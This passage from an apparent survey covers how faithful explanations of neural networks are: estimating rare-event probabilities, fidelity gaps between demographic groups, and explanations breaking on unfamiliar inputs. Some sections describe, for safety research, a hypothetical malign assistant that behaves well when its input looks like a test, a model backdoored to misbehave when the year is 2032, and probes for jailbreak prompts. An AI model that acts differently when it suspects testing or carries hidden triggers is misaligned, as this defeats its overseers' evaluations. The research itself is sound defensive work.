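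Importance sampling is one family of methods in which the tester draws inputs from a different distribution, Q, that makes the event more common. To correct for the change, each occurrence of the event on an input x counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, where P is the original distribution. On average this gives the right probability, provided that Q can produce every input that causes the event.

In the 21-bit model, suppose each of the 20 bits the tester draws matches the pattern with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The whole pattern then appears in about 12% of her draws instead of one in a million. She weights each appearance by (0.5/0.9)^20, or about 0.0000078, and 12% of that is about one in a million, the pattern's original probability. A few hundred draws would give a decent estimate.

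To do this, she has to know which way to tilt each bit. Wu and Hilton get this information from gradients, which indicate how the target token's score would change if an input token changed. Their simpler method makes helpful tokens more likely at each position separately. Their other method takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs on which the target scores highly. It can therefore exploit combinations of tokens, for instance when the target scores highly only if the last two tokens are the same. They adapted this second method from a technique for finding prompts that make chatbots misbehave.

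Neither would help much with the 21-bit model. Changing one of the 20 bits almost never affects the output, so the tester gets no hint about which changes bring her closer to the pattern.

The other family, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often the event would occur under that distribution, without searching for inputs that cause it. The better of its two methods splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic combinations, and sorting makes it possible to quickly count those in which the target token has the highest score. The cruder method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

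Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero when the estimate is exact. The score depends only on the ratio p/q, so a tenfold error counts equally for common and very rare tokens. The score is higher for underestimates than for overestimates by the same factor, at 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

Both importance sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods. Of the importance sampling methods, the one that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the larger models' greater sensitivity to combinations of tokens. Of the extrapolation methods, splitting the activity did better, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing a constant. Results also varied considerably across the eight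 distributions.

The experiment tested something very different from the failures people worry about. The tokens in each input were independent of one another, unlike those in real text, and the event was a single output token, which a developer could simply block.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the scoring also has a weakness. The methods often estimated a probability of exactly zero, for which the score is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

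They also propose a new method that approaches the event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before, and a tester can estimate each of these chances from a small sample. The method applies these steps to the network's internal activity and uses a distribution fitted to ordinary activity to keep the samples realistic. If this distribution fits poorly in the tail, the estimate will be inaccurate.

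When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's splitting method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Its two parts are uncorrelated but not truly independent, which happens to push its estimates up. The best method therefore depends on what the estimate is for, and someone auditing a system for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the one that overestimates.

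### Why a rare event is a test of understanding

Wu and Hilton worked on this at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to stop advanced AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions. The organisation remained more interested in extrapolation than in importance sampling, even though extrapolation performed worse, because importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the event, and sometimes nobody can find them.

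Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. But the probability of a given output is easy to estimate, because the outputs behave like random strings. The 21-bit model is simpler, because anyone who can read its rule can work out the failure rate without running the model.

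The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) applies this to an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything catastrophic. Its developers can search for inputs that provoke bad suggestions and train the assistant not to make them. But users may try inputs that the developers never considered, and a malign assistant might behave well whenever its input looked like a test. Such an assistant would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of making a catastrophic suggestion during testing would be higher than a harmless assistant's, even if both probabilities were far too small to measure by sampling. Even a rough estimate could distinguish the two assistants, because a harmless one would hardly ever produce a complicated catastrophe by accident.

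In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves normally unless its input indicates that the year is 2032. Testers would struggle to forge convincing news from 2032. But someone who could trace the network's workings might find three neurons that each check for a different clue, and see that the model behaves badly if all three fire. They could then estimate how often that happens without producing an input that makes all three fire.

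A listener asked why the probability under ordinary inputs should be informative about inputs that an adversary chooses. Hilton conceded that testers still have to invent plausible situations, as they do when they search for bad inputs, but they don't need to get every detail right. If they don't know who will be president in 2032, they can randomize the name and hope that some of the resulting documents are convincing. They then have to detect a small probability somewhere in a broad distribution, which is easier than finding the one document that works.

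Hilton would judge an explanation by how well it lets an algorithm estimate the model's behaviour, including behaviour too rare to observe. Causal scrubbing instead tests whether the model still performs well after the swaps that the explanation permits. A circuit that leaves out whatever happens when a kiss is involved could do well under causal scrubbing but would mislead the algorithm. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) predicts that explanations that meet Hilton's standard will be formal objects, possibly as large as the network and as hard for a person to follow. They would be written for a computer program, so they would not help a lender or an engineer who wanted to know the rule.

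### Estimates that compete with sampling

*Competing with sampling* sets a target for such explanations. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities roughly, whereas seeing the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10^12, so the explanation has to account for any dependence between the conditions.

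The Alignment Research Center conjectures that understanding never has to do worse than sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Roughly, for any network there is an explanation, not much longer than the list of the network's parameters, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output. The algorithm may take as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and it must satisfy

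(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

which is the accuracy one expects from averaging 1/ε² random runs. As it stands, the explanation could cheat by simply stating the average. The full version therefore gives the network a second input, the context, and requires good estimates on average over random contexts, so that one memorized number won't do.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term that the organisation has not defined formally. Suppose the network returns 1 on a hundred random inputs. Someone who relies on sampling would conclude that it nearly always returns 1. A mechanistic algorithm may count those hundred inputs, but it may extend the result to other inputs only if the network's structure provides a reason to.

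Even a complete success would not guarantee worst-case faithfulness. The principle concerns averages, and its accuracy is itself averaged over contexts, so the estimate for a particular context could still be badly wrong. An estimate of 10^−18 does not prove that the event cannot happen. The approach offers a way to make an average sensitive to inputs that no sample would contain, which addresses dilution directly.

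*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) was the first published result for neural networks. It considered multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of network in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs followed a bell curve. The algorithm estimates the network's average output without running the network on any input. It starts from a summary of the input distribution and calculates the corresponding summary for each layer in turn. The summary consists of cumulants, which include the averages, the variances, the correlations between pairs of neurons, and higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve.

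Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, the best version of their algorithm reaches high accuracies faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width (the number of neurons in a layer). The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used a more common function that is not a polynomial. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

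The algorithm's advantage over sampling grew as events became rarer. A sample of N inputs is nearly useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about the same amount of computation, the algorithm sometimes came within 30% of probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithm often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not tuned it to the hardware.

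All of this concerns untrained networks. The algorithm works because the activity in a wide random network stays close to a bell curve, so a few low-order terms describe it well. Training can make particular higher-order terms important, and the algorithm would have to know which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center hopes to supply this knowledge as "advice" built up through small updates at every training step, and expects that to be much harder than the random case. The organisation's returning executive director calls the whole agenda "an ambitious bet" in the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*.

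For trained language models, the best evidence still favours methods that search for bad inputs, but these methods fail when the inputs are hard to find. Hilton gives backdoors as the standard case in which a mechanistic algorithm would also need advice. There may be no efficient way to tell from the network alone that a backdoor exists, so the algorithm could estimate how often the backdoor is triggered only after receiving advice that identifies it.

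## Explanations that fit some groups better than others

Explanation errors that are common in one group may barely affect the overall average, but they show up in that group's own average. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the possible harm with a doctor who uses a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant facts, such as the name of the hospital. The explanations for male patients show this, so the doctor ignores the model and uses her own judgement. The explanations for female patients wrongly cite fever and heart rate, so she trusts the model and misdiagnoses more women.

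### Two measures of the gap

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define fidelity as a surrogate's average agreement with the original model. If F is the fidelity over all the data and F_j is the fidelity within group j, their two fidelity gaps are

largest shortfall = max over j of (F − F_j)

mean difference = average of |F_j − F_k| over all pairs of groups j and k

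The largest shortfall is the furthest that any group's fidelity falls below the overall average. The mean difference is the average gap in fidelity between groups.

Suppose a surrogate imitates a lender's model on 1,000 applicants, a tenth of whom are over 65.

| Group | Applicants | Surrogate agrees with model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 65 or younger | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
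| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The largest shortfall is 25 percentage points and the mean difference is 27.8. The older applicants account for 30 of the 50 errors.

The shortfall depends on the size of the groups. If half the applicants were over 65 and fidelity within each group stayed the same, the shortfall would drop to 13.9 points, because the older applicants would lower the overall average. The mean difference depends on the number of groups. Dividing the younger applicants into four groups with equal fidelity would reduce it to 11.1 points, because six of the ten pairs of groups would show no difference.

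Balagopalan and colleagues also calculate the gaps with signed errors, which determine whether a surrogate represents the model's bias correctly. Suppose the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the surrogate is always right about the men. For every hundred women, it turns 15 of the model's approvals into refusals and 5 refusals into approvals. The surrogate then approves only 30% of women, so the difference between the sexes appears to be 30 points instead of 20. If it made ten mistakes of each kind, the errors would cancel and the difference would be correct. An auditor who cares only about approval rates could accept that surrogate, but it would still be wrong about one woman in five.

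### Gaps in four datasets

For each of four standard datasets, Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on half the data, fitted surrogates on another 30%, and measured fidelity on a held-out 10%. They did not give any of the models the attribute that defined the groups.

They tested two local methods, LIME and SHAP, and two surrogates that imitate the whole model. The surrogates were a shallow decision tree and a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table gives the largest shortfall, in percentage points, when the original model was the neural network.

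| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| LSAC | Student passes the bar exam | Race (5 groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| MIMIC | Patient dies in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Recidivism | Defendant reoffends | Race (2 groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The paper's headline figure, that fidelity for disadvantaged groups can be up to 21% lower than average, comes from one cell of this table. The other large shortfalls are also in LSAC, which has the most groups. When the original model was logistic regression, no shortfall exceeded 3.7 points.

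The majority group sometimes gets the worst explanations. When there are two groups, the shortfall equals the difference in fidelity between them multiplied by the better-served group's share of the data. LIME's difference on Adult was 20.6 points, three times the shortfall, so the worse-served group must have been men, who make up about two thirds of the data. The majority had the lowest fidelity in seven of the 16 combinations of dataset, model and whole-model surrogate.

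SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature because its scores add up to the model's output by design. That match is not evidence that the individual scores are right. Gaps appeared when the researchers restricted SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to make explanations readable.

Dai and colleagues compared other properties as well as fidelity. They applied six attribution methods to a logistic regression and a neural network on three datasets. Their main fidelity test adds a little noise to every feature except the five with the highest scores. If the model's output changes a lot, the explanation has missed something important. The other properties were:

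- Stability: how little the scores change when the input changes slightly.
- Consistency: how little they change when the method runs again on the same input.
- Sparsity: how few features have a score above a small threshold.

The groups differed significantly in 11 of 36 comparisons for the noise test, 11 of 36 for sparsity, 5 of 36 for stability and 1 of 36 for consistency. With a second fidelity test that works only for logistic regression, the total was 30 of 162, or 18.5%. Chance alone would produce about eight. This is reasonable evidence that gaps exist, but each comparison used only five random splits of the data, so the evidence for any particular gap is weak. A difference in sparsity may also accurately reflect the model, which can rely on more features for one group than for another.

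### Effects on decisions

To estimate the harm, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam, along with an explanation. They assumed the following probabilities that the officer decides correctly:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

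The figures for faithful explanations come from an experiment in which people judged beer reviews with the help of LIME, but the researchers assumed the figures for unfaithful ones. In the simulation, larger fidelity gaps between men and women led to larger gaps in decision accuracy. The researchers estimate that more than 200 of the 60,000 people who apply to US law schools in a typical year would receive a wrong decision because of the fidelity gap.

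The direction of this result follows from the assumptions. If the model is right 90% of the time, an unfaithful explanation lowers the officer's accuracy by 0.9 × 2.8 − 0.1 × 3.0, or about 2.2 points. A group whose fidelity is 15 points lower therefore loses about 0.3 points of accuracy. If the model were right less than about half the time, unfaithful explanations would improve decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and call for studies with real users.

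### Causes of the gaps

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated 20,000 people in two groups and changed one property of the data at a time. They tested only LIME. The table gives the largest difference in fidelity between the groups for each change.

| Change | Largest difference (points) |
|---|---|
| A feature affects the outcome differently in each group (concept shift) | 27.6 |
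| The training data lack part of one group's range (covariate shift) | 4.5 |
| One group makes up a small share of the training data | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

Concept shift would occur if, for example, working longer hours raised income more for men than for women. The 27.6-point difference arose for a neural network that did not receive the group label. With the label, the difference was 5.9 points. For logistic regression, it stayed below 0.6 points because a linear model can't learn such complicated relationships, so LIME's linear surrogates miss less of its behavior.

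By itself, having few members in the training data did the disadvantaged group little harm. When the neural network did not receive the group label, the difference was 0.19 points whether that group made up 5% or 50% of the training data.

Results on the real Adult data differed from those in the simulation. Leaving out a relevant feature had widened the neural network's gap in the simulation, but leaving out nationality, which affects income, slightly narrowed it in the Adult data. Covariate shift also had the opposite effect for some models. The ranking of causes is therefore based on simulated data with simple rules.

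### Language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found gaps between groups in explanations that involve language models. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six attribution methods on five language models, the largest with about 355 million parameters, and measured the explanations' faithfulness, complexity and sensitivity to small changes in the input. Most of the test sentences came in pairs that differed only in gendered words. On these measures, the explanations for male and female sentences differed significantly in 72.4% of 5,040 comparisons, and by at least a fifth of a standard deviation in 54.8%.

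The differences remained when the researchers trained two of the models from scratch on balanced pairs, so biased training data can't be the only cause. They conclude that the explanation methods contribute. But the task in this test was to identify the gender, so the male and female sentences also had different correct answers. A model might look for female words and answer "male" if it finds none. Even perfect explanations of such a model could differ between the two groups. Differences were less common on criminal records, where gender mattered less to the prediction.

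Language models can also write explanations. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five models SHAP scores for people who had received an unfavourable decision, such as a refusal of credit, and asked the models to explain each decision in prose. The researchers then compared the prose with the scores, which measures faithfulness to SHAP but would not detect errors in the scores themselves.

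The study found 19 differences in faithfulness between groups, all in the three less accurate language models. For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. About half of the women had this much experience, compared with a quarter of the men. As a result, the explanations gave the right direction of the most important feature's effect for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

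The employee's group did not cause the mistake. In the same dataset, young employees also had worse explanations than older ones, and relabelling them as older made almost no difference. Grouping employees by experience would have exposed the problem more directly than grouping them by sex or age.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the two most faithful language models in the study, showed no significant differences in faithfulness between groups, although a sample of 100 people per dataset could miss small differences. Language models can also explain their own decisions, and *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the quality of these explanations varies between demographic groups. But the paper describes its measure of faithfulness as a heuristic that does not directly measure the model's internal reasoning.

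Gaps have persisted in some newer systems but not all. The studies use different measures, so they don't show whether the gaps are growing or shrinking.

### Training for the worst group

An ordinary surrogate minimizes the mean discrepancy over everyone, so it loses little by fitting a small group badly. Worst-group training minimizes the mean discrepancy of whichever group has the highest. If D_j is the mean discrepancy in group j and p_j is the group's share of the data, the two aims are

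ordinary training: minimize Σ p_j D_j

worst-group training: minimize max over j of D_j

Worst-group training tries to raise fidelity for the group where it is lowest, not to make the groups equal. In the lending example, a developer could close the gap by making the surrogate worse for younger applicants until their fidelity was also 70%, which would help nobody. Balagopalan and colleagues expect this kind of trade-off and suggest that maximizing the worst group's fidelity may be more appropriate than equalizing fidelity across groups.

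Their own experiments used simpler techniques, with settings chosen to maximize the worst group's fidelity. For the decision tree, they duplicated examples from smaller groups until every group was the same size. LIME fits its surrogates to artificial points that have no group label, so they used Just Train Twice, which fits a surrogate, gives more weight to the points that the surrogate gets wrong, and fits again.

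Just Train Twice narrowed the gaps for the neural network on three of the four datasets, though gaps of one to two points remained in some cases. Equalizing the groups did not help on most datasets, and it substantially widened the gap for logistic regression on MIMIC. This fits Mhasawade and colleagues' finding that a group's small size does little harm by itself, although they varied the original model's training data, not the surrogate's.

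If the mean discrepancy is low even in the worst group, the overall mean is low for any mixture of the groups, just as a low maximum discrepancy guarantees a low mean under any distribution of inputs. The lender's surrogate would then remain accurate on average if the share of older applicants grew, as long as the applicants within each group stayed similar.

But a group's mean is still an average. The surrogate's 30 errors among applicants over 65 could all concern the 30 who rent their homes, and it would then be wrong about every older renter. Dividing the data more finely brings the worst group's mean closer to the worst case, and the two are equal when every input is its own group. The grouping has to separate the inputs where the explanation fails from the rest, however. In the 21-bit model, grouping inputs by their first bit would not reveal the exception, and only someone who already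 knows the exception's pattern can group inputs by that pattern.

Small groups also give noisy results. Balagopalan and colleagues left out intersections, such as women of a particular race, because the samples would have been too small. If a surrogate's true fidelity is 95% in each of 20 groups, and a tester samples 20 people from each, there is a 79% chance that at least one group will show a fidelity of 85% or less.

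A tester can't measure fidelity for a group that nobody has labelled, but the total number of errors sets a lower limit on it. The lender's surrogate makes 50 errors, so its fidelity is at least 50% in any group of 100 applicants, but it could be wrong about everyone in a group of 50 or fewer.

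## Explanations tested on new kinds of input

A tester can find a fidelity gap only between groups that appear in her data. After a distribution shift, people apply the explanation to inputs unlike any she tested, such as reviews of another product or code in another language. The explanation may fail on these inputs even if the model handles them well. Researchers often fit an explanation to a model's activity on particular data, and fitting tends to discard whatever made little difference on that data.

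The 21-bit model is an extreme case. Suppose a network implements the model's rule with one neuron that is active only when the 20-bit pattern appears. A summary of the network's activity on a thousand random inputs could omit this neuron and almost certainly still match the network on all of them. But it would not reproduce the network's response to the pattern.

### Brackets nested in new ways

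In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They trained the networks to predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. After "([]{", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}", because the curly bracket is the most recent one still open. They scored only predictions of closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after the brackets they close.

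A transformer moves information between positions with attention heads. At each position, a head compares a list of numbers called a query with a list called a key at each earlier position, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match best. These networks had two layers with one head each. Roughly, the first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second layer's head uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways:

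- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most, here over 1,000 training strings. The researchers kept the top few directions and discarded the rest.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries from those strings into groups, then replaces each one with the centre of its group.
- One-hot attention takes all the information from the best-matching position and none from the others. It doesn't depend on any data.

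They then compared each simplified model with the original on strings it had not seen. Some had familiar structures, meaning the same order of opening and closing brackets as a training string but different bracket types.

| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | SVD with four directions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | Perfect | Nearly always the same prediction | Faithful |
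| New structures | Nearly perfect | Often a different prediction | Faithful |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Often a different prediction | Slightly more accurate than the original |

An analyst using the SVD simplification would conclude that the network handles new structures badly, when it handles them almost perfectly. Clustering failed in the same way. The one-hot simplification would lead her to overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting.

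An SVD version that keeps eight directions suggests a cause. The network's activity strongly encodes whether a depth is odd or even. When the original model makes a mistake on moderately nested strings, its head has often picked a bracket two levels too shallow or too deep, and the simplified head makes similar errors. At depths 11 and 12, which are beyond those in the training data, the simplified model fails, while the original often succeeds. The discarded directions apparently carry finer distinctions between depths, which strings within the training depths rarely require.

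The one-hot version fails for a different reason. On deep strings, the original head sometimes gives the right bracket the most weight but also gives a lot to other brackets, which makes the answer wrong. One-hot attention puts all the weight on the right bracket in these cases, so it can't explain the original mistake.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons why SVD and clustering lose information. The strings used for fitting may not have contained the relevant variation. Adding deeper strings might then help, but only if someone knows in advance which inputs to add. Or the variation may have been present but too weak to be kept. If one direction has 99 times the variance of another, dropping the weaker direction preserves 99% of their combined variance, even if the output depends heavily on the weaker one.

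The researchers repeated the SVD test on a more practical task. They trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. They then simplified one head at a time and looked only at characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, a statistically significant difference. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible drop in agreement, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

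The gap was small for spaces and keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 cut the match on repeated names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for other languages. That head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The low-dimensional version therefore understates how well the copying works in unfamiliar code. These models are small, and the researchers expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger discrepancies.

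### Attribution scores on unfamiliar reviews

An attribution method calculates new scores for every input rather than relying on a summary of old data, as SVD does. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found that the usual measures of an attribution method's faithfulness often rose on unfamiliar text, although they had expected its faithfulness to fall.

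The researchers trained the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of reviews from one source, then tested it on that source and two others. For each review, an attribution method ranked the words by importance. The researchers then measured two properties of each ranking. Sufficiency is how well the model's confidence in its prediction holds up when it sees only the top words, and comprehensiveness is how far that confidence falls when those words are removed. Higher scores are better on both measures. They averaged each score over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and repeated the tests with words ranked at random.

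The table gives the sufficiency scores for a model trained on Yelp's business reviews. Input × gradient multiplies each word's internal representation by its gradient, and scaled attention does the same with attention weights.

| Test reviews | Random words | Input × gradient | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| SST (sentences about films) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
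| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Between Yelp and SST, the score for input × gradient rises from 0.24 to 0.41, but random words also score 0.41 on SST. Scaled attention also scores higher on SST, but its lead over random words shrinks from 0.09 to 0.04. Since a random ranking contains no information about the model, the rise must come from the texts and how the model responds to them, not from better explanations.

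Scaled attention beat random words in every test. Its lead in sufficiency was larger out of domain than in domain in six of the 12 out-of-domain tests, smaller in five and unchanged in one. These results are no evidence that shift generally makes this method better or worse. Other methods were less reliable. When a model trained on reviews of musical instruments classified reviews of groceries, removing random words scored 0.27 on comprehensiveness, higher than DeepLift (0.25) and plain attention weights (0.22). Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend relying on an attribution method out of domain only if it beats the random baseline, and treating a larger lead as a sign of greater faithfulness.

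They also tested models that select some words from a review and then classify it from those words alone. Out of domain, these models were about as accurate as ones that read the full text. The selected words faithfully show what the classifier used, but not why the first stage selected them.

### A circuit that outperforms its model

For circuits, the new kind of input can be a prompt with three words added. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) presents a circuit for indirect object identification with 26 attention heads in seven classes. The paper describes the circuit as a three-step process that finds the names, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left.

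Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which these steps should fail. One begins with Mary and John going to the store, adds "Mary was happy", and stops just before naming the person John gives a drink to. Both names occur twice, so removing repeated names leaves no name to output. GPT-2 small still favours "Mary", with about 89% confidence. Another variant mentions Mary three times.

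The researchers measured performance by the log probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one, averaged over 200 prompts of each kind. They defined faithfulness as the circuit's score divided by the full model's, so the ideal value is 1. Errors on individual prompts could cancel out in these averages, but here the averages differ enough to show a problem.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
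|---|---|---|---|
| Right name occurs once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Right name occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right name occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit gets nearly all of the new prompts right, and more decisively than the model it is meant to explain, even though the three-step account implies that it should fail on them.

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test circuits. In the original prompts, only the second "John" repeats an earlier name. The circuit therefore includes the connections that carry information from this word to the heads that detect duplicates, and the test replaces the information from other words with averages. The new prompts are harder because the second "Mary" is a duplicate too, but the circuit lacks the connections that would carry this information to the duplicate-detecting heads, so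 the test removes it. Those heads detect only "John", later heads suppress "John", and the circuit favors "Mary". In the full model, several of these heads give about equal weight to both names.

The researchers then looked for circuits that would explain the full model on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, but added 10 connections to the original circuit's 110 when the right name occurs twice, and 20 when it occurs three times. The new connections carry information about the repetition of "Mary", which lowers the circuit's performance to roughly three quarters of the full model's, a much closer match than before.

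It remained unclear how the model chooses between two duplicated names. The choice seems to depend partly on their order, which nothing in the three steps predicts. One early head gives more weight to the word after whichever name comes first, and both the model and the new circuit perform better when the first name is the right one.

Nainani and colleagues describe their findings as surprisingly strong generalisation, which is fair for the components, since the same heads do much the same jobs. But the original circuit and the three steps would both have predicted the model's behaviour on the new prompts poorly, though for different reasons. An explanation can therefore identify the right components for a new kind of input and still be wrong about what they do together.

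### Sparse autoencoders and missing features

Finding a circuit for each task by hand is slow, so much recent work instead breaks a network's activity into pieces automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity at some point in the first one as a combination of features. It has many features to choose from but uses only a few at a time, in the hope that each will correspond to a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives the usual training objective, which in simplified form is

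minimize the mean of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

In the objective, h is the original activity, ĥ is the reconstruction, z_j is the strength of feature j, and λ sets the penalty for using features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses an autoencoder variant that fixes the number of active features. The objective is an average over the training text, so leaving out a feature that matters only in rare or unfamiliar text barely raises it.

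In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. They trained probes on the activity of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, and tested them on other datasets and on jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. (A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.) The test also included prompts that look harmful but aren't, such as a request to write a harmful sentence in capital letters.

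An ordinary linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the raw activity, was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected features to help, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts.

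To find out whether the autoencoder had discarded relevant information, Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on its reconstruction of the activity. The table shows how much worse the probes performed on the reconstruction than on the original activity.

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
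| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original autoencoder, the loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on held-out familiar ones. Someone testing only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstruction keeps nearly all the information relevant to harmful intent. Fine-tuning on conversations reduced the loss only slightly, though it closed about half the gap between the feature-based probes and the linear probe.

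The experiment doesn't show why the features did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the autoencoder may have missed the right ones. The researchers were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task. They had also used the features to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in the training data, such as questions appearing only among the harmless ones. Removing these differences probably improved the linear probe, so the comparison understates what the features contributed. Even so, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing several other negative results alongside its own.

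*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on eight datasets with shifted test examples. The shifts included translating the text into another language and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the model's raw activity generally did better than probes on sparse autoencoder features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

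A shift can consist of new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example with three concepts. The training data pair the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. On that new pair, the autoencoder failed to reconstruct the data even when trained with the correct values of the concepts. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of features separately for each input, succeeded. This suggests that some of the failures come from the autoencoder's quick, fixed way of choosing features, and that a slower method could avoid them.

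Results for images are more favourable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers built on features generalised to unfamiliar images better than those built on the original activity. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found that using features to steer an image classifier could improve accuracy on familiar kinds of image and reduce it on others. Steering only when the fraction of variance unexplained was low avoided most of this loss of accuracy, and needed no labels. This fraction is the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activity, and a value above 1 means that the autoencoder does worse than always guessing the average.

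A high reconstruction error is therefore a useful warning that the explanation does not cover an input. A low error is weaker evidence that it does, because leaving out a feature that contributes little variance barely raises the error, as in the bracket networks.

### Attribution graphs

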